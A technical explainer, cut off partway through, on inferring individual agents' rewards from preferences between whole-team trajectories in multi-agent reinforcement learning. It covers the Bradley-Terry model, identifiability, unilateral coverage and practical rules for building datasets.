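# Assigning credit to individual agents from preferences between whole-team trajectories

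## The task: from comparisons of teams to rewards for agents

Preference-based multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a team of agents (robots, game characters, language models) from comparisons of the team's behaviour, instead of from a numerical score that an engineer wrote in advance. Suppose two robots carry boxes from a loading dock to a shelf, and a judge watches two recordings of the pair and picks the better one. In recording A, robot 1 carries five boxes to the shelf and robot 2 carries one. In recording B, each robot carries two. The judge picks A, where six boxes reach the shelf instead of four. The training procedure has to work out from that choice how each robot should change its behaviour, although the judge didn't assess either robot individually. Robot 2 carried more boxes in B, the recording that the judge rejected.

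An engineer could count boxes and use the count as a reward, but that is not enough once the goal includes things like agents staying out of each other's way. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives "fluid teamwork" as an example of behaviour that is hard to define mathematically. A person watching two recordings can often still tell which one shows more of it.

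A *joint trajectory* is the complete record of what every agent observed and did, and a *joint segment* is a stretch of one. A *team-level preference* is the judge's ranking of two joint trajectories or segments as wholes. *Credit assignment across agents* is the division of responsibility for the outcome among the agents.

### The cooperative setting

Most work in this field describes the situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, set out, the environment has a state $s$, which for the robots would be the position of both machines and every box. Each of $n$ agents receives a local observation $o_i$, which shows part of the state, and picks an action $a_i$. Together the actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with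 probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. One reward function $r(s, \mathbf{a})$ scores each step. The goal is a set of policies, one rule per agent for choosing actions, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward carries no index for the agent, and this is what makes the setting cooperative: whatever the team earns, every member earns.

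In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agents a reward $r$ after each step, but in the preference-based version they never see it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, assume that a true reward exists and that the annotator's choices follow it, while the agents learn only from the choices.

Nearly all the methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use global information, such as the full state and the joint action. After training, each agent acts only on its local observation. The learned reward is used only during training, so it can depend on what both robots did even if robot 2 can never see around the shelf.

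### From a verdict to a reward

The standard bridge from comparisons to rewards is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to short clips of a single agent. A neural network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each step, the rewards in a clip add up to a total $\hat R$, and the difference between two totals fixes the probability that the judge prefers one clip:

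$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}, \qquad \hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(\mathbf{o}^A_t, \mathbf{a}^A_t).$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The formula is the same for a team, except that $\mathbf{o}_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ cover the observations and actions of all the agents.

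Suppose the network gives recording A a total of 3.2 and recording B a total of 2.0. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that the judge picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, about 0.77. Totals of 103.2 and 102.0 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training then adjusts the network to make the judge's actual answers more probable. With a label $y$ of 1 when the judge prefers A, 0 when the judge prefers B and 0.5 for a tie, the cross-entropy loss over the dataset is

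$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\Big].$$

In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the judge picks A and 1.46 if the judge picks B, so a surprising answer changes the network much more. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) use a loss of this form on joint segments in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*. Papers differ in how they handle ties; Liu and colleagues discard them.

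Because the model sums rewards over a clip, it assumes that the judge does not care when in the clip something good happens. It also assumes that errors vanish as the difference in total reward grows, but people who get bored or click the wrong button make errors even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which would lower the 0.77 to about 0.74.

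Their full procedure is a loop, and most later work keeps the same structure. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the current $\hat r$ as the reward. Meanwhile, the system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour for a human to compare, and refits $\hat r$ to the answers. The clips lasted one to two seconds, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with people each took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

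### Credit across time and credit across agents

If each robot recording lasts 50 steps, the total of 3.2 is a sum of 50 step rewards, and the comparison doesn't show which steps contributed to it. This problem is *credit assignment across time*, and it arises with a single agent too. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase "credit assignment problem" for inferring the rewards of single states and actions from preferences over trajectories.

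With two robots, we also have to divide each step's reward between them. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) rightly lists dividing reward across steps and dividing it between agents as separate difficulties. The 50 steps and two robots make a grid of 100 entries, and a comparison constrains only their total. The predicted probability is 0.77 whether robot 1's entries sum to 3.0 and robot 2's to 0.2, or each robot's entries sum to 1.6.

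Experimenters can partly solve the problem of assigning credit across time by cutting recordings into short clips, but this doesn't help them assign credit across agents. A two-second clip limits the judge's answer to a few steps, but it still includes every robot on the team. Credit across time is also not a settled problem. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes existing methods for offering little analysis of it, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tries to credit single steps from comparisons alone. A method can assign credit well across time without providing any way to divide the credit for a step between teammates.

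### One reward for everybody

The simplest approach is to fit one team reward and train every agent on it, without dividing it among them. Liu and colleagues do this with teams of language models. The team makes several attempts at each task, four in their experiments. The reward model scores each attempt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. The result, called the *advantage*, measures how much better than usual the attempt went. If the robots made four attempts with predicted totals of 3.2, 2.0, 2.6 and 2.2, the average would be 2.5 and the best attempt would have an advantage of +0.7. Training then makes everything both robots did in that attempt more likely, including the minutes robot 2 spent standing still.

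That looks careless, but the mathematics supports it. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the policies close to their starting point, the gradient for agent $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \tilde A \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}) \right],$$

where $\tilde A$ is the shared advantage, $\theta_i$ the parameters of agent $i$'s policy $\pi_{\theta_i}$, and $h_{i,t}$ what the agent has seen and done so far. The agents choose independently given their histories, so the probability of a joint action is a product of individual probabilities, and only agent $i$'s factor depends on $\theta_i$. On average, then, the shared number pushes each agent in the direction that raises the team's predicted reward. If standing still really costs the team boxes, robot 2's idle attempts will score worse on average than its busy ones, and the signal will show up eventually.

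Learning from a shared team reward can take many attempts. Suppose each of the $n$ agents' contributions to that reward varies from attempt to attempt, independently and by the same amount. Each agent then accounts for $1/n$ of the variance in the reward that trains it, which is half in a team of two and a tenth in a team of ten. The rest is noise from that agent's point of view, and the number of attempts needed to average it out grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. The extra attempts require more computation but no more judgements, because the reward model does the scoring. However, they cannot correct errors in the reward model. If robot 2 never made a visible difference in the comparisons, the learned reward may barely respond to what robot 2 does.

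Liu and colleagues compared their learned team reward with the true one on four tasks, each with two agents that could not communicate:

| Task | Measure | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Quality score | 93.5 | 86.3 |
| Writing Python functions | Test pass rate (%) | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| Calling software tools | Functionally correct (%) | 43.8 | 22.7 |
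| Planning a short trip | Plans that meet all commonsense constraints (%) | 76.2 | 70.5 |

The difference between this table's two columns shows the loss from learning the reward from comparisons, which is modest for the trip and severe for the tools. It doesn't show the loss from sharing a reward, because both columns come from the same training algorithm, MAGRPO. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that MAGRPO attaches the same number to every decision in a trajectory.

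The same experiments compared teams of two and three agents on the two tasks where a third agent made sense. On tool calling, training raised two agents from 12.8% to 22.7%, but three agents only from 17.5% to 18.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to harder credit assignment and to the reward model having to learn from longer inputs with no more comparisons than before. The experiment does not separate these explanations. On trip planning, three agents gained more, rising from 63.1% to 72.6%, while two agents rose from 66.2% to 70.5%. There the third agent had a distinct job, because the researchers split one role into dining and sightseeing. Two tasks and a step from two agents to three are thin evidence about scaling, and the argument from variance is a stronger reason to worry about larger teams.

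The programming task also produced a *lazy agent*, an agent that has learned to contribute little even though contributing more would help the team. When Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of comparisons, one agent did all the work while the other stayed idle. Adding more comparisons did not change this. They attribute the problem to the underlying language model, which does not cooperate by default.

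Giving each agent its own reward is not necessarily safer than giving the team a shared one. *Locality Matters* (2021), which studies large teams with ordinary numerical rewards, calls local rewards critical for learning at scale but warns that using them naively can produce greedy agents that fail to cooperate. For example, a robot rewarded only for its own boxes has no reason to clear the aisle for another robot. A shared reward does not create this conflict, and it may be enough for a small team with plenty of simulated experience.

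### The line of work, and another meaning of "preference"

By 2011, researchers were training single agents from ratings and rankings, though some of that work depended on hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Most methods for teams date from 2024 or later. Kou and colleagues describe a 2024 reward model that uses a transformer to distribute a team-level preference over both agents and time steps. In 2025, *O-MAPL* learned value functions from the comparisons without an explicit reward model, and *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* used a language model to guide credit assignment. Also in 2025, Kou and colleagues trained policies directly, using extra labels about individuals. In 2026, Liu and colleagues applied preference learning to teams of language models, and Mu and colleagues gave each agent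 its own judge.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, "preference" has a different meaning: a list of weights on objectives. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a vector $\omega$ with non-negative entries that sum to 1, and score a team by the weighted sum of its results. A warehouse manager who puts 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on battery life has stated a preference in this sense without comparing any recordings. A paper's title may not show which meaning it uses. The title of Bui, Mai and Nguyen's work on sparse rewards also begins with "Preference-Guided", but that work is about comparisons. Both meanings apply in *LEMUR* (2026), which learns reward models from comparisons made by teachers who each have a private set of weights over several objectives.

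### The decisions in order

Somebody who wants to go beyond the shared reward has a series of choices to make, and the early ones limit the later ones.

The task begins with choosing which recordings the judge sees. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but in their tests this hurt performance on some tasks. Liu and colleagues found that gathering comparisons over four rounds of training instead of in advance, with the same total number of pairs, raised the tool-calling score from 7.5% to 14.8%. With a team, it also matters whether a pair of recordings can reveal anything about one particular agent.

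The next choice is what to model for each agent. One option is a *per-agent reward*, with the agents' rewards adding up to the team's. Another is a per-agent value function, which estimates future reward from a given situation instead of the reward for one step. *Value decomposition* means writing the team's value as a combination of the agents' values, and the *mixing network* is the learned function that combines them.

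Once the algorithm has a model of each agent, it still needs a signal to train them on. It could train every agent on the team's reward. It could compute a *local advantage*, an estimate of how much better one agent's action was than that agent's usual behaviour. Or it could use a *difference reward*, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received had one agent taken a default action. If the learned total for recording A is 3.2, and would be 2.9 with robot 2 parked at the dock, robot 2's difference reward is 0.3.

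The practitioner may also decide that team-level answers provide too little information, and ask about individual agents. Mu and colleagues argue that judging a whole team overloads people as the team grows and its roles diverge. In their example, a battle game, one person must weigh attackers, defenders and supporters together. They also object to ranking teammates against each other, because a comparison between agents with different jobs may be meaningless. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise assumes a separate label for each agent on every pair of trajectories. But ten agents then require ten answers per pair, and Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to collect a preference for every agent or every turn.

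To test the result, many experiments replace the human with a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares trajectories using the true reward. Researchers can then collect comparisons without human labelling and measure the trained team against the true reward, which the agents never see. A high team score is weaker evidence of correct credit assignment than it seems, because robot 1 can earn most of it alone.

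## Choosing trajectory pairs that can tell agents apart

A large set of comparisons can determine the total value of a team's behaviour without determining how much each agent contributed. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. The judge has to compare pairs of trajectories in which the agents' behaviour changes separately, and experimenters usually have to create such pairs on purpose.

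### What the judge's answers leave open

Write the learned team reward as a sum of two per-agent rewards, $\hat r = \hat r_1 + \hat r_2$. The judge's answers constrain only differences between the team's totals. Now take any function $g$ of the robots' observations and actions, add it to robot 1's reward and subtract it from robot 2's:

$$\hat r_1' = \hat r_1 + g, \qquad \hat r_2' = \hat r_2 - g.$$

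The new rewards still add up to $\hat r$ at every step, so every total and the likelihood of the judge's answers stay the same. If $g$ equals robot 2's whole reward, robot 1 gets the credit for every box that either robot carries, and the model predicts preferences exactly as well as before. In a team of $n$ agents, $n-1$ of the rewards can be any functions, as long as the remaining one makes up the difference. The split that training produces comes from the network's random starting weights and the details of the optimiser.

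Some ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the example of replacing a fixed reward with a random one that has the same mean. This changes none of the answers from a judge who compares trajectories by expected return, and most uses of a reward depend only on the mean. Moving $g$ from one robot to the other is also harmless if both robots train on the total, but it matters if each robot trains on its own share, because a robot whose share is zero gets no reward for working.

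### Two robots and three sets of weights

The usual remedy is to let each robot's reward depend only on that robot's own observation and action. This rules out most choices of $g$, but it isn't always enough.

Suppose each of two robots has a weight, the value of each box it carries. If the robots carry $b_1$ and $b_2$ boxes, the team's total is $w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2$. Suppose the true weights are $(1,1)$ and the robots have learned to work in step, so that in every pair the judge sees, both robots carry one more box in recording A than in recording B. The difference in totals is $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and the judge prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88. Weights of $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ give the same probability, as do weights of $(5,-3)$, which penalise robot 2 for carrying boxes. Even a million such comparisons would provide information only about the sum of the weights, not the difference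 between them.

Other kinds of pairs do separate the weights. The table gives the predicted probability that the judge prefers A:

| Extra boxes in A (robot 1, robot 2) | Weights (1,1) | Weights (2,0) | Weights (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0, +1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| +1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| +3, −1 | 0.88 | above 0.99 | 0.12 |

The row in which only robot 2 carries an extra box is an example of *unilateral variation*, a pair of trajectories designed so that only one agent's behaviour differs. If 100 judges compare such a pair, about 73 should prefer A under the true weights, compared with 50 or 88 under the wrong ones. The sampling error is three to five votes, so 100 answers are easily enough to distinguish the true weights from the wrong ones.

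Unilateral pairs are the simplest way to separate the robots, but other pairs can work too. A pair in which robot 1 carries one more box and robot 2 carries one fewer separates the three sets of weights even more widely. The pair of recordings from the opening example, shown in the last row, is also informative because the robots' behavior did not change in the same way between the two recordings. In general, with one weight per agent, the comparisons must contain as many independent patterns of change as there are agents.

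Weights of $(2,0)$ are a worse error than moving $g$ between the robots, because moving $g$ never changes the team's total. Weights of $(2,0)$ give the right differences between totals only while the robots work in step. If robot 2 stops and robot 1 carries on, the true total falls but the $(2,0)$ total doesn't, so training both robots on the shared total doesn't avoid this error.

Rating players in sports and games has posed the same estimation problem for decades. Generalised Bradley-Terry models and TrueSkill, Microsoft's ranking system for online games, infer individual players' skill from team results. If two players are always on the same team, these models can infer only their combined strength. Online players change teams between matches, which gradually separates their ratings, but a trained robot team keeps the same line-up unless the experimenter changes it.

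Regularisation can't replace recordings in which the agents behave differently from each other, because it splits credit using an assumption about the size of contributions. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, would choose $(1,1)$ from the in-step data because $1^2+1^2$ is smaller than $2^2+0^2$. That happens to be correct here, but ridge regression would choose $(1,1)$ from the same data if the truth were $(2,0)$. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses ridge regression to split a numerical team reward among agents that act one after another, and describes credit in such teams as "under-determined". Its penalty relies on the same kind of assumption to fill in for actions that are rare in the data.

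### When an agent's own observations are enough

Restricting each reward to the agent's own observation and action does settle the shares under three conditions: the data contain every combination of robot 1's behaviour with robot 2's, the robots' observations don't overlap, and the true team reward is a sum of one part per robot. To see why, hold robot 2's observation and action at $x_2$ and change robot 1's from $x_1$ to $x_1'$. Robot 2's part cancels:

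$$R(x_1', x_2) - R(x_1, x_2) = r_1(x_1') - r_1(x_1).$$

The comparisons determine the left side, so they determine robot 1's reward up to a constant. In longer recordings, the same cancellation applies to sums over steps, but it doesn't settle which step earned the reward.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved a related result. They fit team values, using numerical rewards instead of preferences, as a sum of one function per agent. They assume that the agents chose their actions independently while collecting data, that every joint action had some chance of occurring, and that each agent's observation reveals the underlying state $s$. The least-squares solution is then

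$$Q_i(o_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid o_i, a_i\,] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s\,] + w_i(o_i),$$

where $y$ is the team value that the fit is aiming at. The first term is the average team value when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates behave as they did in the data. The second is a baseline that is the same for all of agent $i$'s actions. The functions $w_i$ are arbitrary except that they add up to zero across the team. Each condition in this result corresponds to a way in which the shares can come loose.

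*Correlated behaviour* violates the assumption of independent choices, and successful training tends to produce it. For example, once two robots have learned to take turns at the dock, their trajectories will rarely show what happens when one of them breaks the pattern.

*Shared observations* explain the leftover functions $w_i$. If both robots can see how many boxes are on the shelf, a model can give the credit for a full shelf to robot 1, to robot 2, or to any mixture of the two. This is harmless in Wang and colleagues' setting, because $w_i$ does not depend on the action and so cannot change which action looks best. A model of rewards needs more care here than a model of action values, because an agent that trains on its own reward tries to reach observations with high reward. If only robot 1's reward rises as the shelf fills, robot 2 has no reason to fill it.

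*Interactions* between agents mean that no sum of individual parts gives the correct team reward. Suppose a heavy box needs both robots, and the team earns 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. In the recordings, robot 2 tries to lift 90% of the time and robot 1 only 10% of the time, independently. The best additive fit by least squares values robot 1's lifting at 0.9 and robot 2's at 0.1, although their roles in the task are identical. Robot 1's lifting gets the higher value because robot 2 is usually lifting too. The values would differ under the Bradley-Terry loss, but they would still depend on how often each teammate lifted in the data.

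Deshmukh and colleagues test an extreme case, an XOR game. In the standard two-player form, the team earns the reward when exactly one player picks a given option. If both players choose at random, neither player's choice affects the average reward, so an additive model gives both zero credit. Deshmukh and colleagues add features for pairs of actions, which let their model represent the interaction but also make it larger. A team of ten, for example, has 45 pairs of agents.

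### What unlimited comparisons would recover

In their 2025 work on sparse rewards, Bui and colleagues proved what a learner could recover from unlimited preference data. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model: the judge's impression of a trajectory equals its true return plus random noise, and the better impression wins. The dataset contains every possible pair of trajectories at least $N$ times, and $N$ goes to infinity. The proof also requires a model flexible enough to represent the answer. The learned reward $R$ then approaches one that satisfies

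$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t R^*(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + c$$

for every trajectory, where $R^*$ is the true team reward and $c$ is a single constant. For each pair of trajectories, only one predicted difference in return maximises the expected log-likelihood, and that is the true difference. Matching all the differences leaves only the overall level free. The constant raises every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best.

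The theorem concerns the team's return and doesn't determine each agent's share. Bui and colleagues' algorithm, IMAP, writes the team reward as a weighted sum of local rewards, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ plus a constant, and uses the local rewards to give each agent its own training signal. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $r_1$ leaves $R$ unchanged, as does moving shared terms between agents, so the guarantee on the total doesn't extend to the local rewards.

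No real dataset could meet the condition on the data, either. Two robots with five actions each, over 50 steps, have about $10^{70}$ possible sequences of joint actions. In practice, the network has to generalise from a tiny sample, so the choice of pairs matters again. In the experiments with rule-based labels, the pairs come from the current policies, and the label always favours the trajectory with the higher final reward. The theorem assumes noisy labels, where the judge's rate of disagreement shows how far apart two trajectories are. The rule-based labels have no noise, so they show only which trajectory is better.

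### Why one good team is too little data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied which trajectories a fixed dataset must contain to learn a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Their theory covers games in which the players' rewards can differ or conflict. They assume that every pair of trajectories has a separate label for each agent, which provides much more information than one label for the whole team.

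To measure coverage, they describe each trajectory by a list of features and take the difference $d_k$ between the two trajectories in pair $k$. These differences form a matrix, which gives the uncertainty about any change in behaviour $x$:

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_k d_k d_k^\top, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(x) = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}.$$

The term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. For the two robots, let the features be the number of boxes each one carries, and set $\lambda = 1$. After 100 pairs in which the two numbers change in step, the uncertainty about an extra box from robot 2 alone is 0.71, and it is still 0.71 after 10,000 such pairs. If robot 2's number changes alone in 50 of the original 100 pairs, the uncertainty falls to 0.14.

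Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of coverage. *Single-policy coverage* means the data represent the equilibrium well. *Unilateral coverage* adds every joint policy that one agent can reach by deviating alone. *Uniform coverage* requires all joint policies. If each of ten agents had five alternatives to its equilibrium policy, these levels would involve 1, 51 and about 60 million joint policies, respectively.

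Two small games between opponents prove that single-policy coverage is not enough. Each player has a first and a second move, and in both games the payoff is 0.5 when the players' moves match. When the moves differ, a combination that pays 1 in one game pays 0 in the other. In one game, the equilibrium is for both players to make their first move, and in the other it is for both to make their second. A dataset with only matching moves covers both equilibria, but an algorithm can't tell from it which game produced the data. Whatever policy the algorithm returns, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.5 in at least one of the games.

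The players in the proof's example are opponents, so the proof doesn't show that a cooperative team must fail without unilateral data. When all agents share one reward, a central learner can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, and Zhang and colleagues point out that covering the best policy is enough for a single agent. Unilateral variation becomes important for a cooperative team when the goal is to determine what each agent contributed, as in the two-robot calculation.

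Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient to find an approximate equilibrium. The algorithm in the proof makes a pessimistic estimate of how much each player could gain by deviating, and picks the joint policy with the smallest total estimated gain. This algorithm is too slow to run in practice, so their experiments use a simpler method.

Mu and colleagues use unilateral pairs to search over joint policies. Their idealised algorithm starts from a joint policy, replaces one agent's policy with a candidate, and records a segment from each version of the team. If that agent's own teacher prefers the new segment, the agent keeps the new policy. The search ends when no single replacement is preferred, at which point the joint policy is by definition a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium can be poor. If both robots ignore the heavy box, neither can improve anything by lifting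 alone, so the search stops there. No unilateral comparison from that starting point shows the value of lifting together.

### Experiments with mixed datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with four kinds of recordings: teams of experts, teams of experts with one less skilled member, teams of less skilled agents, and teams that act at random. They mixed these in different proportions while keeping the total size fixed. A scripted teacher produced the labels, with Bradley-Terry noise. In Overcooked, two agents prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen. In Reference, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other one knows. In Spread, agents try to cover several landmarks without colliding. The table gives the return of the trained team, where higher is better:

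| Dataset | Expert : one weaker : all weaker : random | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 238.9 ± 3.5 | −18.9 | −21.2 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | 221.8 ± 26.7 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | 35.3 ± 55.2 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | 3.4 ± 7.2 | −29.0 | −21.0 |

In Overcooked, replacing a quarter of the expert-team recordings with unilateral ones, in which one team member is weaker, raised the return from 35 to 222 with one learning algorithm and from 50 to 215 with another. A third algorithm scored zero with either dataset. In Reference, unilateral recordings made no difference, but adding recordings of random teams to the expert ones helped. In Spread, the mixture hardly mattered. In Tag, where three agents chase a fast target and need precise movements, the share of expert recordings mattered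 more than variety.

These results are stronger evidence for using varied data than for using unilateral data. In the recordings with one weaker member, one agent behaves differently from its teammates, but the team's overall skill is also intermediate. Either difference from the expert recordings could explain the results. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no dataset combines expert, random and uniformly weaker teams without also including the unilateral recordings. The most varied dataset, which contains both unilateral recordings and uniformly weaker teams, had the highest average in Overcooked and a much smaller spread between runs.

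Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason why variety helps. Expert teams often have fixed habits from the start of an episode, such as a particular movement or signal. A reward model can learn to recognise the habit instead of the useful work, and its predictions will look good as long as only experts have the habit. Accuracy on individual steps was also a poor guide to the final result. In Overcooked, the model trained only on experts had the lowest error in its step rewards, 1.72 against 2.04 for the most varied dataset, but the team trained with it barely scored. Step error can mislead because, for example, rewarding a team for cooking a dish instead of serving it gives nearly the same return over an episode but a large error at each step.

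The benefit did not grow with team size in the one test of scale. In Spread with seven agents, training on the Mix-Unilateral dataset gave a return of −25.5 per agent, slightly better than the −26.3 from training on expert data alone. Agents that acted at random did better than both, with −23.6.

### When some labels are wrong

Unilateral pairs usually make up a small part of a dataset, so the division of credit between agents is fragile. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comparisons separate robot 1 from robot 2. Someone who can alter 2% of the labels could flip those 20 and reverse all the evidence about each robot's share of the credit. Because the other 980 labels are unchanged, the learned model would still predict nearly all of the team preferences.

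*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* analyses the general problem, in which an attacker inspects the dataset and changes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including the trajectories. Each pair has one label per agent, as in Zhang and colleagues' theory. The algorithm estimates each agent's reward with a form of maximum likelihood that discards suspicious examples, then looks for a joint policy with a small *Nash gap*, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone.

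With $m$ comparisons and uniform coverage, the bound on the gap scales roughly as $n\varepsilon + n/\sqrt{m}$. With only unilateral coverage, it scales roughly as $n\sqrt{\varepsilon} + n/\sqrt{m}$, plus a term that shrinks with more computation. If 1% of the data is corrupt, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, so narrower coverage can make the guarantee much weaker. More data reduces only the $n/\sqrt{m}$ term, so it can't remove the effect of a constant fraction of corrupt data. It is an open question whether any method can do better than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with unilateral coverage.

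The work contains no experiments, and these rates are hard to turn into numbers for a real project. The full bound for uniform coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length, so it is useless for a 50-step recording. The algorithms that look for a Nash equilibrium are too slow to run. A faster version instead finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent gains by ignoring it.

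Separate labels also remove the problem from the start of this section. If robot 1 has its own label, adding $g$ to its reward changes the predicted label, which can be checked against the data. Neither Zhang and colleagues' result nor the result on corrupted labels shows that unilateral coverage is enough when the judge gives only one label for the whole team.

### Building the dataset

The theory and the experiments suggest some practical rules for team-level comparisons:

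1. Check the recordings before paying for labels. For each candidate pair, measure how much each agent's behaviour changed, and compute the matrix $\Sigma$. A direction with a small eigenvalue shows which agents' contributions the data can't separate. For two robots that work in step, that direction is $(1,-1)$. The calculation needs no answers from the judge.

2. Change one agent at a time. Replace its policy with an earlier or weaker version, keep the teammates' policies and the starting state the same, and compare the result with the original team. With ten agents, two replacement policies for each and 20 answers per pair, this takes 400 answers. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did with a single agent, can find such pairs only if the pool already contains them. Models with weights $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ agree perfectly about robots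 that work in step.

3. Record how the teammates react. Robot 1 may carry an extra box when it sees robot 2 slow down, and the judge will then see no difference in the total. The reward model should use what both robots actually did, because a label that says only "robot 2 was replaced" would suggest that robot 2's work has no value. New recordings also cost time. Deshmukh and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that rerun a team with one action changed, since each rerun needs another evaluation of the reward.

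4. Use independent random variation where special recordings are too expensive. If every agent independently sits out 10% of episodes, about 15% of random pairs in a team of two will differ only in whether robot 2 took part. In a team of ten, the figure for any particular agent is about 3%, or 30 pairs in 1,000.

5. Make the differences noticeable but not overwhelming. If only robot 2 changes, by $k$ boxes, the statistical information that one answer gives about its weight is $k^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the better recording. With a true weight of 1, this is 0.20 for one box, 0.42 for two and 0.28 for four. Beyond two or three boxes, nearly every judge gives the same answer, and the answers reveal less about how much each box is worth.

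6. Include pairs in which two agents change together if the task may need cooperation. For the heavy box, the judge should see neither robot lifting, each robot lifting alone, and both lifting. It also helps to vary the quality of the teammates, because an agent's contribution can depend on them.

7. Keep enough expert recordings for the agents to learn precise skills, and mix in weaker teams so that the experts' habits don't become a substitute for good work. Zhang and colleagues' results in Tag and Overcooked point in these two directions, and the right balance depends on the task.

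8. Ask several judges about the pairs that separate agents. These comparisons are few, and a handful of wrong answers can shift the credit while the model's overall accuracy hardly moves.

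## Fitting a reward model with a separate output for each agent

Researchers usually first fit a reward model to the pairs the judge has labelled. The model then scores every step of a larger body of experience, and an ordinary multi-agent algorithm trains the team on those scores as if they were rewards from the environment. In Kou and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, for example, the model learns from 500 labelled pairs per dataset and then scores 3,000 unlabelled pairs.

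This approach is convenient because everything after the reward model is standard software. However, the second stage cannot detect mistakes made in the first. If the model overrates standing near the shelf, the algorithm will train robots to stand near the shelf. Kou and colleagues also object that one number per step limits how much information from the judge's answers can be passed on. Some single-agent evidence supports them. In the six environments of *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, fitting a reward model was no better than using the same comparisons directly, and it was worse when a sum of step rewards explained the comparisons poorly. One-stage methods such as Bui and colleagues' O-MAPL skip the reward model.

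At each step, a reward model for a team can output either one number for the whole team or one number per agent, with a rule for combining them. With separate outputs, the algorithm can train every agent on the combined number or train each agent on its own output. If the model divides the reward wrongly among the agents, the error directly affects their training only in the second case.

### How one label reaches every agent

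The simplest model gives each agent its own reward network and adds up the results over agents and steps:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_i(o_{i,t}, a_{i,t}).$$

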